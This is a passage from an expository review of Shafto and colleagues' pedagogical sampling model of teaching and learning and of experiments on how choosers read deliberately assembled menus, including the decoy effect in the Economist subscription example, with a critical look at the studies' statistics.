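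The value of α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. At zero, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit, and the learner's belief stays at 2/3. At 1/2, the belief rises with each round but levels off at 3/4. At 2, it reaches 10/11 after one round. As α grows without limit, the teacher shows only the best example, and the learner is certain after one round. Shafto and colleagues give a reason not to make α too large. A teacher who shows only the best example must know exactly what the learner believes and considers possible. A teacher who is slightly wrong about the learner does better to spread their choices over several good examples. Shafto and colleagues set α at 1 throughout the 2014 paper.

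The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose two concepts both contain x and y. Teacher and learner could treat x as a signal for the first concept and y as a signal for the second, or the reverse. Either code would satisfy both equations, and so would picking at random. The starting guess determines which solution the iteration reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when the teacher can also show things outside the concept, and from strong sampling otherwise. Without a shared starting point, the equations alone don't determine how teacher and learner should interpret each other.

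### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and Goodman presented an early version of this work, *Teaching games*, at a conference in 2008. In that study, too, adults drew different conclusions depending on whether a knowledgeable teacher or a naive demonstrator had selected the examples. The 2014 paper reports three experiments, each with a different kind of concept.

In the first experiment, 73 undergraduates played a game about a rectangle on a square board. Eighteen started as teachers. They saw the rectangle and clicked on two points to help someone else work out where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will choose inside points at opposite corners, since these rule out the most alternatives, and outside points close to the edge. The teachers' choices fit both predictions. After correction for area, 87% of their inside points were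 in the corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicks, and 97% of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

These 18 then became learners. Another 26 people were only learners. Both groups believed that a teacher had chosen the points they saw, although the researchers had generated them. A comparison group of 29 had no teacher and chose which two points to ask about. When both points were inside the rectangle, the two groups who believed they had a teacher drew rectangles with the points in the corners, but the comparison group did not. The comparison is imperfect because the group without a teacher also saw different points.

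A learner who trusts a teacher can learn faster, making a strong guess about a rectangle from two points. A learner who sees random points would need six particular ones to be completely certain of the rectangle, four just outside its edges and two at its inner corners.

The second experiment avoided the problem with the comparison group. It used a category with no sharp boundary. The category consisted of 27 cards showing lines from 8 to 22 mm long, most of them close to the average. Twenty-eight students each chose three cards to teach someone about the range of lengths. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, a mix that random draws of three cards would produce about 18% of the time. The teaching model fitted the choices significantly better than strong sampling did.

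Another 84 people each saw three cards, either chosen by teachers or drawn at random, and rated how likely new lines were to belong to the category. Within each group, the researchers told half the people that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that the cards were drawn at random. People who were told that a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lines, whichever cards they saw. Strong sampling can't explain this, because the cards come from within the category in both stories. The teaching model can, because a teacher would choose short and long lines to mark out the range, whereas three random cards would probably miss the extremes. As the model also predicts, the range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but were told that a teacher had chosen them. The false story made them too confident about where the category ended.

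The third experiment, with 86 undergraduates, used three causally related variables. Switching one on could switch on others, but not reliably. In a "common cause" structure, variable 1 causes both 2 and 3. In a "chain", 1 causes 2 and 2 causes 3. In a "common effect" structure, 1 and 2 each cause 3. Teachers chose two demonstrations for each structure. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.97 for the common cause, 0.94 for the chain and 0.96 for the common effect. These correlations are high, but each compares only six possible pairs of demonstrations.

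Learners then judged cases in which the results alone could not determine the causal structure. In one case, someone switches on variable 1 twice, and all three variables come on both times. This fits a common cause and a chain equally well, but a teacher of the chain would have used the second demonstration to switch on variable 2, showing that it affects 3 and not 1. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the demonstrations therefore favoured the common cause. In a similar case, the comparison group also leaned towards the common cause. Learners who had taught first leaned clearly further than the comparison group, but for those who had only heard about a teacher, the difference was borderline (p = 0.054).

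The best examples are sometimes away from the edge of a concept. In 1997 Judith Avrahami and colleagues had people teach categories whose members were hard to tell apart by eye, such as small semicircles and slightly larger ones. The teachers mostly avoided examples near the boundary. Shafto and colleagues found that their model also selects examples away from the boundary when it allows for errors of perception, because a learner could mistake a borderline example for a member of the other category. Even six-year-olds select examples with some care. When Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman (2010) asked six-year-olds to teach someone a fact about all dogs, the children tended to choose a varied set of breeds over three dalmatians.

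### From teaching to any purpose

Teaching is only one reason for doing something in front of another person. *Learning from others*, the 2012 paper with the cafés and Bob's two buttons, puts lessons and other actions into a single formula:

P(h | a, e, g) ∝ P(e | a, h) × P(a | g, h) × P(h)

Here a is the action, e is its effect, g is the person's goal, and h is now a hypothesis about how the world works. P(e | a, h) is the probability that the action would have this effect if h is true, and P(a | g, h) is the probability that someone who has this goal and knows that h is true would take the action. Shafto and colleagues assume that people are more likely to take an action the more likely it is to achieve their goal.

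If the person acts at random, the psychological term is the same for every hypothesis and drops out. If the person wants a physical result, the term favours some hypotheses over others, as it did when Bob wanted the light on. If the person wants the learner to believe the truth, the term becomes the teacher's equation with α = 1. The same formula could also represent an intention to deceive.

Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009) tested adults on Bob's box. When someone who knew how the box worked and wanted the light on pressed both buttons, participants inferred that the light needed both. When the person didn't know how it worked, participants were unsure. Shafto and colleagues think this may explain why children copy even the steps in an adult's demonstration that seem pointless. A knowledgeable adult is less likely to include a step that does nothing, so copying the seemingly pointless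 steps is reasonable.

The 2012 paper also describes a case where a learner can infer much more from an action if it is meant to teach than if it only serves a physical goal. Tim has a complicated toy, and he pulls a knob that makes it squeak. Suppose the toy could have zero, one or two functions, all equally likely beforehand. The squeak rules out zero and leaves one and two at 50% each. If Tim just loves squeaking, these probabilities don't change, because he would pull the same knob whether or not the toy did anything else. But if he is teaching someone how the toy works, he should show everything it does. After one round of reasoning, the learner gives "one function" a probability of 69%, and this approaches 100% with further rounds.

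### The toy with hidden functions

This prediction matters in practice because a child who is sure that a toy does only one thing has little reason to look for more. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested it on preschoolers in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*. Glessmer (2015), in *Can there be “too much” instruction?*, reports that the study had 85 children in four groups. In the teaching group, an adult said she would show the child how her toy worked, demonstrated one function, a squeak, and added "This is how my toy works!" Another group saw her break off the demonstration, a third saw an adult who didn't know the toy set off the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The children then played with the toy alone.

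Shafto and colleagues report in *Learning from others* that the children in the teaching group tried fewer actions and found fewer of the toy's other functions than those who saw the accident. In a second experiment, teaching also narrowed exploration more than seeing an action done for an ordinary goal. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that teaching makes learning efficient because children waste less effort on irrelevant actions, but it also makes them less likely to discover anything new.

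A narrow choice of examples can have a similar effect in school. Nicole McNeil (2008) noted that early arithmetic problems are nearly always written like 2 + 1 = 3 rather than 3 = 2 + 1. Children can reasonably draw the wrong conclusion from this about what the equals sign means.

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have a different account of why teaching affects children. They argue that eye contact, pointing and the child's own name lead children to expect information that holds for a whole kind of thing. In a 2008 experiment by József Topál and colleagues, an adult used such signals while repeatedly hiding a toy in container A, then hid it in container B in full view. Ten-month-olds often kept searching in A, but less often when the adult had not used the signals. On Csibra and Gergely's account, the infants had learned that A was the place for toys. Shafto and colleagues consider the two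 accounts compatible. The signals would change the learner's prior about what a teacher is likely to teach, while the teacher's selection affects the likelihood.

Zsoldos and Király separated the teacher's signals from the teacher's selection. They tested 148 children aged four and five with a toy with four functions. In the teaching condition, an adult demonstrated one function and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" In a new condition, the adult let the child explore, took the toy away as soon as the child found a function, and said the same thing. Two comparison conditions left out the remark, and a fifth group only played.

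| | Share of playing time on the first function | Different actions tried | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated, with the remark | 52% | 4.44 | 0.72 |
| Child discovered, with the remark | 53% | 5.75 | 1.09 |
| Adult demonstrated, then broke off | 29% | 6.16 | 1.34 |
| Child discovered, without the remark | 43% | 6.09 | 1.03 |

Children who heard the remark spent more time on the first function, whether they or the adult had found it. But only those who had also seen the demonstration tried significantly fewer actions than the children who simply played. The sampling account would predict roughly this, because an adult who chooses only one function to demonstrate suggests that there are no others. Commenting on a function the child happened to find doesn't suggest this, since the adult didn't choose it.

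The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Children in the teaching condition found significantly fewer functions than those who simply played, but the planned comparison for the number of functions found (p = 0.044) missed the study's significance threshold, which was stricter because there were two comparisons. In another analysis, the remark reduced the number of actions across both kinds of condition. The researchers also replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function for themselves, which may have left more adventurous children in those groups.

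### How far people take the reasoning

The full solution of the two equations assumes that each person thinks about what the other thinks, without limit, but people may do much less. In the 2014 experiments, learners who had already played teacher showed all three effects predicted for rectangles and all four predicted for causes, while those who had only learned from a teacher showed two of each. For instance, when one point was inside the rectangle and the other outside, only people who had taught first tended to put the inside point in a corner.

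Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they would use for each concept. As learners, they can then recall the answer instead of working through the teacher's reasoning, which gets harder with every round. They also stress that their equations describe the result of the reasoning, which people might reach without explicit recursion.

A learner's answers alone may not show how many rounds of reasoning the learner used. In the example with a and b, a belief of 4/5 could come from one round with α at 1, or from unlimited rounds with α at about 0.68, meaning the learner reasons perfectly about a less consistent teacher. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need separate evidence about α, such as the examples the same people choose when they teach.

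### What teachers assume about learners

The model also assumes that teacher and learner consider the same hypotheses. Suppose the teacher wants to convey that the word applies to both a and b, and thinks the learner is considering only the two original hypotheses. The teacher shows b and expects the learner to be certain. But if the learner is also considering a third hypothesis, that the word applies to b alone, and initially thinks all three are equally likely, their belief in the right one is only 1/3. The teacher chose well given a mistaken belief about the learner. *When naïve pedagogy breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2023) similarly concludes that adults decide rationally how to teach but misrepresent what learners believe.

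Teachers can also know things about learners that the model leaves out. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach bead patterns. Each of 18 imaginary villages liked necklaces with three particular patterns, each two or three beads long. The teacher made one ten-bead necklace in two colours, from which a learner would have to work out all three patterns.

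Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second fits 46. If all the sets that fit were equally likely, a learner would be right one time in 14 with the first necklace and one time in 47 with the second. The teaching model therefore ranks the first higher. Its equations include no measure of simplicity, but it tends to rank simple necklaces higher because they usually fit fewer wrong sets.

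The teaching model described people's choices better than strong sampling did. People also made simpler necklaces than either random selection or the teaching model would. For the patterns 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, while the model favoured 1000000101. Read from left to right, people's necklace shows the three patterns one after another. Adding a preference for this layout to the teaching model gave the best fit. The layout preference alone did worse, as did a preference for simplicity alone. Teachers therefore seem to reason about what a learner will conclude and to expect the learner to read from left to right.

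In a second experiment, 295 learners each saw 18 necklaces, six from human teachers, six from the teaching model and six from random selection, without knowing which were which. They identified the most patterns from the human teachers' necklaces, fewer from the model's and the fewest from the random ones. On the scale of the statistical analysis, the human necklaces' advantage over random ones (0.70) was about twice the model's (0.35). When the learners made new necklaces, the human examples helped, but the model's were not significantly better than random ones.

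The learners showed less sign of sophisticated reasoning. On average they identified 0.99 of the three patterns. A simulated learner identified 1.17 under strong sampling, an assumption that leaves out the teacher's reasons for preferring one necklace to another. In 30% of trials, people reported patterns that did not fit the necklace they saw, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. Overall accuracy can't show how any of them reasoned, but on this task the teacher's careful choice of example helped people who may not have considered the reasons for that choice.

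## How choosers read a menu that someone assembled for them

A menu is like a lesson in that someone decided what to include, and readers can ask why. But a chooser usually wants to get a good option, not learn a concept, so the presenter's reasons matter only if they affect which option looks best.

The best-known example is a subscription page that *The Economist* once used, which the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describes in his book *Predictably Irrational*. The page offered a year of online access for $59, a year of the print edition for $125, and a joint plan with both for $125. When Ariely showed these plans to students, 16% chose online access, 84% chose the joint plan and nobody chose print alone, according to Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*. *Explaining Choice Behavior* (Durkin, Caglar and colleagues, 2015) points out that people tend to choose the online plan when the page offers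 only the online and joint plans. Adding the print plan, which nobody chose, therefore seems to make the joint plan much more popular.

### The attraction effect

Psychologists call this the attraction effect, or sometimes the decoy effect or asymmetric dominance effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described it in 1982. The added option is the decoy, the option clearly better than it is the target, and the remaining option is the competitor. The effect occurs when adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the target over the competitor.

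On the newspaper's page, the print-only plan is the decoy, the joint plan is the target and the online plan is the competitor. The joint plan costs the same as print alone and adds online access, so hardly anyone has a reason to prefer print alone. The online plan is $66 cheaper than the decoy but lacks the print edition, so it isn't clearly better. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that many experimenters use a stricter definition, in which the decoy must be worse than the target on every attribute. The print-only plan doesn't meet that definition because it costs the same as the joint plan, but it meets the original one, which requires only that one option as a whole is better than the decoy and another isn't.

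The softmax rule with fixed utilities can't produce an attraction effect, because a third plan would take customers from the other two in proportion.

Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists studies that found it in choices between consumer products, gambles, simple perceptual judgements, animals and even slime mould. But in *The Limits of Attraction*, decoys did not make the targets more popular when people, from university students to Fourth of July picnickers, could see or experience the options' qualities instead of reading them as numbers. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl et al., 2023) found a robust effect when the visible differences were in quantity, such as a bottle's volume. When they were in kind, such as its colour, the decoy made people less likely to choose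 the target. The newspaper's plans differ in both quantity (price) and kind (print access).

Slime mould can't reason about who set out its food, so such reasoning can explain at most some of these results. But a reader of the newspaper's page might still learn something from the print-only plan, as the diner learned about the kitchen from the snails, although what the reader would learn is less obvious.

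### Learning which features count

Shafto and Bonawitz (2015), in *Choice from among intentionally selected options*, proposed a formal model in which a chooser can learn from a menu which features are worth considering. Durkin and colleagues, including Shafto and Bonawitz, describe the idea in words. A person should prefer a life raft to a laptop when drowning, but the laptop when they have a paper to write, because the relevance of floating and word processing changes even if their tastes don't. Most menus are harder to judge, and when it is unclear which features matter, the chooser can look for hints in what the presenter decided to offer.

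The equations here are a reconstruction from the published descriptions, not the chapter's own notation. An option's utility is a sum over its features:

U(option | relevance) = Σ_f r_f × w_f × x_f

Here x_f is how much of feature f the option has, and w_f is how much the chooser values that feature when it is relevant. The last term, r_f, is 1 if the feature is relevant to this choice and 0 if it isn't. The weights stay the same from one menu to the next. The chooser knows them but is unsure about the relevance of each feature, and estimates it from the menu by Bayes' rule:

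P(relevance | menu) ∝ P(menu | relevance) × P(relevance)

The chooser then works out each option's expected utility, averaging over what might be relevant, and picks the best one. Replacing this last step with a softmax rule would allow for errors.

Durkin and colleagues present the intentional selection model as a middle ground between two views of choice. On one view, every option has a fixed utility, so adding an option should not change how people rank the others. On the other, utilities shift with the context, which fits the experiments better but makes it hard to explain why people's choices are as regular as they are. In the intentional selection model, an option's utility can change with the menu because the chooser's beliefs about relevance change, while the underlying weights stay the same.

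The middle term of Bayes' rule, P(menu | relevance), describes how the presenter chooses a menu. It corresponds to the teacher's equation in pedagogical sampling, but applies to a set of options. Durkin and colleagues suggest that a presenter who considers a feature relevant will offer options that differ on it. For example, the presenter would include both red and non-red options to draw attention to colour, and both expensive and cheap ones to draw attention to price.

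Suppose there are four widgets: a blue triangle, a blue square, a red triangle and a red square. Either colour or shape matters, but not both, and a presenter shows a chooser two of the widgets. If colour matters, the presenter picks at random from the four pairs that differ in colour, and if shape matters, from the four that differ in shape. A chooser who sees a blue triangle and a red triangle can be certain that colour matters, because the presenter would not have shown two triangles if shape mattered. A chooser who sees a blue triangle and a red square learns nothing about which feature matters, since that pair has a probability of 1/4 in either case.

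Options can also show the range of what is available. If two mark the extremes of price, a third between them suggests where the middle lies. Durkin and colleagues think their account may help explain the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. People choosing between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, better one picked each about equally often. When the researchers added a third camera at one extreme, more people picked the one now in the middle.

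### The newspaper's plans in numbers

The same reasoning can reproduce the newspaper result with some invented numbers. Suppose a chooser initially thinks print access is as likely to matter as not. A newspaper deliberately includes a print-only plan with probability 0.6 if print access matters and 0.2 if it doesn't. After seeing the print-only plan, the chooser believes that print access matters with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.75.

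Print is worth $100 to this chooser if it matters and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected value rises from $50 to $75. The joint plan costs $66 more than the online plan, so the chooser would pick the online plan from the two-plan page and the joint plan from the three-plan page. Adding the print-only plan changes the choice even though no one would buy that plan.

If a website fault had put a random plan on the page, the print-only plan would be equally likely to appear whether or not print matters. The chooser's belief that print matters would stay at 0.50, so the online plan would remain the better buy.

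The chooser might learn something different if the newspaper apologized and said it had meant to remove the print-only plan. In this example, the newspaper leaves the plan out with probability 0.4 if print matters and 0.8 if it doesn't. Its decision to remove the plan therefore lowers the chooser's belief that print matters to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third.

| How the print-only plan came to be on the page | Belief that print matters | Expected value of print | Better buy |
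|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't there, and the chooser draws no conclusion from that | 0.50 | $50 | Online |
| The newspaper put it there on purpose | 0.75 | $75 | Joint |
| A random fault put it there | 0.50 | $50 | Online |
| The newspaper meant to remove it | 0.33 | $33 | Online |

Someone who sees only two plans, but considers that the newspaper could have sold print alone and doesn't, should also end up at one third. Newspaper buyers may not reason this far.

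The result depends heavily on the figures of 0.6 and 0.2, and the rule about contrasting options doesn't obviously justify them. The online plan and the joint plan already differ in print access, but both include online access. Adding a plan without online access creates a new contrast, so on a strict reading of the rule, the longer menu should make the chooser think that *online* access matters. That wouldn't favour the joint plan over the online plan, because both have it.

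Besides contrast, Durkin and colleagues argue that with two plans it is unclear which difference explains the higher price, and that the third plan makes the set more representative and draws attention to print. A simpler justification would be that a newspaper has little reason to sell print by itself unless it believes that some readers want it. Either idea could support figures like 0.6 and 0.2, but the chooser would then need to know how newspapers work as well as see the contrasts in the menu, so the verbal account fits the newspaper example but does not quite predict it.

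### What would a friend offer?

Durkin and colleagues first tested whether people make different assumptions about a set that someone chose than about one formed by chance. They recruited 95 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, and excluded 12 who failed an attention check.

The researchers told 40 of the remaining participants that a friend visiting a widget factory had texted to ask which widget they would like as a gift. Widget 1 was triangular and blue, Widget 2 was square and red, and Widget 3 was triangular, but the message broke off before giving its colour. The other 43 participants read about the same three widgets, but in their version the widgets came from a machine and a coin flip decided each shape and colour. Everyone had to guess whether Widget 3 was blue or red.

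People who had heard about the friend guessed red more often (28 of 40, or 70%) than people who had heard about the machine (14 of 43, or 33%), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). People apparently expected the friend to offer three different widgets, since a second blue triangle would add nothing to the choice.

The difference overstates how much people inferred about the friend. A coin flip decided the colour of the machine's widget, so both guesses were equally good, yet two-thirds of that group guessed blue. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the well-known mistake of expecting random results to alternate more than they do, so that after a blue widget and a red one, blue seems due. Some participants may also have ignored the coin and assumed that triangles were blue, because the only other triangle was. Compared with even odds, the friend shifted people's guesses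 by 20 percentage points, not 37.

The task also tests only part of the model. A participant can guess red by assuming that friends don't offer the same thing twice, without concluding anything about whether colour or shape is relevant. Colantonio and colleagues call the task a proof of concept and later moved it to an appendix. They went back to the newspaper to test whether assumptions about the presenter affect what people choose.

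### Two subscription experiments

Both subscription experiments used a fictional newspaper and more participants from Mechanical Turk, who received $0.50 each. The intentional group saw an online plan, a print-only plan for $125 and a joint plan for $125, and chose one to buy. The accidental group saw the same three plans, but the researchers told them the website had not been updated and the print-only plan was not meant to be available, although they could still buy it. The control group saw only the online and joint plans.

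The online plan cost $59 in one experiment and $99 in the other. After exclusions, the $59 experiment had 106 participants and the $99 experiment had 97. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* (Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues, 2021) reports how many participants chose the online plan and how many chose the joint plan. The rest must have chosen print alone.

| Price of online plan | Group | Online | Joint | Print only | Joint as a share of online and joint |
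|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | Intentional | 24 | 12 | 0 | 33% |
| $59 | Accidental | 27 | 5 | 3 | 16% |
| $59 | Control | 28 | 7 | not offered | 20% |
| $99 | Intentional | 12 | 18 | 2 | 60% |
| $99 | Accidental | 23 | 8 | 1 | 26% |
| $99 | Control | 22 | 11 | not offered | 33% |

For the $59 experiment, the 2021 paper reverses the table's counts for the intentional and accidental groups, apparently by mistake. It gives the accidental group counts of 24 and 12, which add up to 36, but that group had only 35 members. The order in the table also reproduces the paper's overall test results.

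The results match what the intentional selection account predicts. In both experiments, the joint plan was most popular when the newspaper had apparently offered print alone on purpose. When the print-only plan was there by mistake, people chose much as they did when it was absent. Colantonio and colleagues observe that theories in which choice depends only on the options and their stated prices, such as Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, should predict no difference between the intentional and accidental groups, because both saw the same plans.

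Even so, the decoy had a much weaker effect than in Ariely's classroom. At the original prices, 84% of his students chose the joint plan, compared with a third of the intentional group. The students saw a magazine they had probably heard of, while the online participants saw a newspaper that didn't exist. Nobody in the newer experiments spent any money, and six people across them chose print alone when the same imaginary $125 would have bought online access too. Some may have had a reason, such as wanting less time on screens, but others may have answered carelessly.

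### How strong is the evidence?

The 2015 and 2021 papers report on the same participants. The group sizes and main test results are identical, so the later paper is a fuller analysis of the original data, not a replication. No independent replication seems to have been published since. The researchers have put their data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive.

The evidence from the $59 experiment is weak. Choices differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.048) and between the intentional and accidental groups (p = 0.049). But the model is about how people choose between the online plan and the joint plan, and these tests also count people who chose print alone. Only three people did, and the control group did not have that option. Recalculating the overall statistic from the counts shows that print-only choices account for nearly two-thirds of it. They account for about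 half of the statistic comparing the intentional and accidental groups.

When Colantonio and colleagues compared only the online and joint plans, the intentional group did not differ significantly from the accidental group (p = 0.07) or the control group (p = 0.15). These were one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The comparison with the control group is the usual test for an attraction effect, so the $59 experiment doesn't clearly show an attraction effect that the apology could have removed.

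The 2015 paper reported a significant difference from the control group (p = 0.042) because it used a different test. Seven of the 35 people in the control group chose the joint plan, and the researchers tested whether the intentional group's choices were consistent with a true rate of exactly 20%. But with only 35 people, the control group's true rate could plausibly be anything from about 10% to 36%, a range that includes the intentional group's 33%.

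The $99 experiment gave clearer results. In a comparison of only the online and joint plans, the intentional group differed from the accidental group (p = 0.007) and from the control group (p = 0.03). Because they made three such comparisons, Colantonio and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three, which gives about 0.017. (The paper prints 0.167, but its conclusions match the smaller number.) Only the difference between the intentional and accidental groups is significant at the lower threshold.

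Across the two experiments combined, 45% of the intentional group chose the joint plan, compared with 21% of the accidental group and 26% of the control group. When groups are compared only within the same experiment, the p-value is below 0.01 for the difference between the intentional and accidental groups and about 0.02 for the difference between the intentional and control groups. This analysis was unplanned, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the wording about the print-only plan affected people's choices.

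Durkin and colleagues also claimed that the attraction effect disappeared when the print-only plan was accidental, which is harder to establish. The accidental and control groups did not differ significantly in either experiment, but real differences often go undetected in small groups. At $99, the joint plan's share was 7 or 8 points lower in the accidental group than in the control group, with a margin of error from roughly 30 points lower to 15 points higher, so an accidental decoy could have had a moderate effect in either direction. Colantonio and colleagues recommend larger samples. A researcher would need around 170 people in each group, about five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 20% and 33%.

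### Why a higher price might matter

The researchers raised the price of the online plan because they expected this to increase the difference between the intentional and accidental groups. At $99 and $125, the plans differ less in price, so a chooser who judges relevance by contrast should think that price matters less. Print access might then have more influence on the decision.

The simple model with invented numbers makes no such prediction. In that model, someone picks the joint plan if their belief that print matters, multiplied by what print would then be worth to them, is more than the extra cost. With an extra cost of $66, print would have to be worth more than $132 at a belief of 0.50, but only more than $88 at a belief of 0.75. The print-only plan therefore changes the decision of people who value print between these amounts. When the extra cost falls to $26, that range becomes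 about $35 to $52. The effect of the decoy grows only if more people fall in this lower range than in the higher one, and the experiments did not measure how many people fall in each.

The joint plan became more popular in all three groups, as one would expect when it cost only $26 more than the online plan. The change was significant in the intentional group (p = 0.03) but not in the other two, which Colantonio and colleagues take as a sign that price differences affect how strongly people respond to an intentional menu. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the groups changed by different amounts. The odds of choosing the joint plan tripled in the intentional group and doubled in the control group, a difference that could easily arise by chance with so few people.

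### Ratings of print access

People in the $99 experiment also rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them to have each kind of access. These ratings measure the model's step where people infer relevance more directly than the choices do.

| Group | Average importance of print access | Average importance of online access |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 51.9 | 69.6 |
| Accidental | 31.2 | 79.8 |
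| Control | 32.2 | 76.2 |

The intentional group rated print access significantly higher than the accidental group (p = 0.014) and the control group (p = 0.019) did. Ratings for online access did not differ significantly. This fits the claim that the print-only plan made people think print was relevant. It fits the strict contrast rule less well, because that rule suggests the third plan should have made online access seem more important.

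However, participants gave these ratings after choosing a plan, and Durkin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adjusted their ratings to agree with their choices. Someone who has just picked a plan that includes print may feel obliged to say that print is important. In the intentional group, 20 of 32 people had picked such a plan, compared with 9 of 32 in the accidental group and 11 of 33 in the control group. The average ratings follow the same pattern, but they would do so even if the menu had affected the choices in some other way and people had then rated print to match.

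Colantonio and colleagues also found that a person's rating of print strongly predicted whether they had chosen a plan that included it, accounting for about 65% of the variation. This relationship would appear whether the rating reflects the reason for the choice or a justification made afterwards. Asking some people for ratings before they choose, or without any choice at all, would help to separate the two explanations.

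It is also hard to use either the ratings or the choices as evidence that weights are stable, because the model multiplies a feature's weight by its relevance and only the product affects what someone buys. A person who starts to think print is relevant will choose the same plan as a person who starts to like print more, and both would probably give the same answer when asked how important print is to them. A researcher might distinguish them by checking whether the change carries over to a later choice from a different presenter. If the newspaper's menu only changed what seemed relevant on that page, the person should be no more interested than before in a print subscription from somebody else.

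### What the apology may have told people

The comparison between the intentional and accidental groups is the best evidence for the account, because both groups chose from the same plans. But the apology about the website may have changed more than people's beliefs about the newspaper's goals.

The accidental condition may have made people doubt the price. If nobody has updated the web page, the $125 for print alone could be last year's figure. Readers who suspect this have less reason to see the joint plan as a bargain than readers who believe the newspaper currently charges $125 for print. Colantonio and colleagues predicted that people in the accidental group would treat the price as unrepresentative of the plan's relevance and value. The results could therefore reflect only an inference about market prices, not one about which features the newspaper wanted readers to consider.

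The apology may also have led people to ignore the print-only plan, since the newspaper had said it shouldn't be there. If a decoy works only because people compare it with the target and the target looks better, a decoy that people ignore will have no effect. The accidental group would then make the same choices as the control group, which is what happened, even if no one had thought about the newspaper's intentions.

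Colantonio and colleagues consider two other ways the apology might have affected people, both of which would have worked against their prediction. A plan available only by mistake might seem scarce and therefore desirable, but only three of the 35 people in the accidental group at the lower price chose it. Mentioning print in the apology might also have drawn attention to it, which should have made it seem more important, but the accidental group rated print lower than the intentional group did and chose it less often. Neither scarcity nor attention seems to explain the results, though this doesn't rule out that people doubted the price or ignored the plan.

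The apology told people that the newspaper had decided not to sell print alone, which in the worked example is evidence against print. If people in the accidental group reasoned this way, they would be less interested in print than people who learned nothing about the newspaper's wishes. The joint plan's share was slightly lower in the accidental group than in the control group both times, but the differences are much too small to be evidence that they did.

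A clearer experiment would change only how the print-only plan came to be on the page. For example, researchers could tell everyone that all the prices were current and all the plans were really on sale. They could then tell one group that the newspaper's editor had picked the three plans, and the other that a computer had picked them at random from a longer list. Both groups would have the same reason to trust the prices and take each plan seriously. If the joint plan was still more popular in the editor group than in the computer group, the newspaper's apparent purpose would be a much more likely explanation.

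### Experimenters are presenters too

If the account is right, it also affects how to interpret older experiments on choice. An experimenter who gives someone two or three options is a presenter, even if the experimenter considers the options arbitrary. Participants may reasonably assume that someone chose them for a purpose. Colantonio and colleagues argue that many theories of choice treat the options as if they had no particular source or were drawn at random, and that participants may not share that assumption.

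Colantonio and colleagues discuss an experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2014) on how people respond to unfairness. In earlier studies, participants who could either punish a selfish person or do nothing mostly chose to punish. When FeldmanHall and colleagues added other options, such as compensating the victim, participants preferred compensation. They may have inferred from the short menu that they were being asked whether the offender deserved punishment, and from the longer one that they were being asked how to deal with the whole situation. But Colantonio and colleagues note that participants may have preferred compensation all along and chosen it once it was available. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary whether the options seemed deliberately chosen.

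The wording of an option can also be informative. In experiments by Lim Leong and colleagues (2017), people judged a basketball player to be above average when they read that he makes 40% of his shots, and below average when they read that he misses 60% of them. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but people may take the speaker's choice to mention successes or failures as a hint about how the player compares with others.

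Colantonio and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning might explain part of the endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. People who receive a gift that the giver seems to have chosen to suit them may infer that it is worth keeping, so they should be less willing to trade it than people who receive it at random. This prediction is testable, but the explanation can't easily account for the classic results, in which people were reluctant to sell ordinary mugs and pens that nobody had matched to their tastes.

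The chooser's guess about the presenter can also be wrong. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues (2012) described a mismatch they called the presenter's paradox. People who put together a package tend to assume that each good thing adds to its value, while people who evaluate it tend to judge it by something closer to the average and so prefer a shorter list of only the best items. A job applicant may add a minor prize to a strong CV to show one more strength, and the recruiter may conclude that the applicant had run out of better things to mention.

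## Other reasons why an added option changes choices

The print-only plan could change what people buy even if they never wonder why the newspaper offered it. They might treat the three plans as a sample of what newspapers generally sell and use it to judge whether a price is high or low, much as the diner used the snails as evidence about the world. Or they might learn nothing from the menu and prefer the joint plan only because it looks good next to the print-only plan.

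Much of the research on both ideas concerns the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular relative to another when a third option puts it in the middle. Itamar Simonson described the effect in 1989. An example is the camera that became more popular once a more extreme one was added. Unlike a decoy, the third option doesn't have to be worse than either of the others, only more extreme. The effect still violates the independence principle.

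### Taking the middle size

Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, showed how a fully rational buyer could choose the middle option. The buyer knows how his tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits him, so he infers that from the products on offer.

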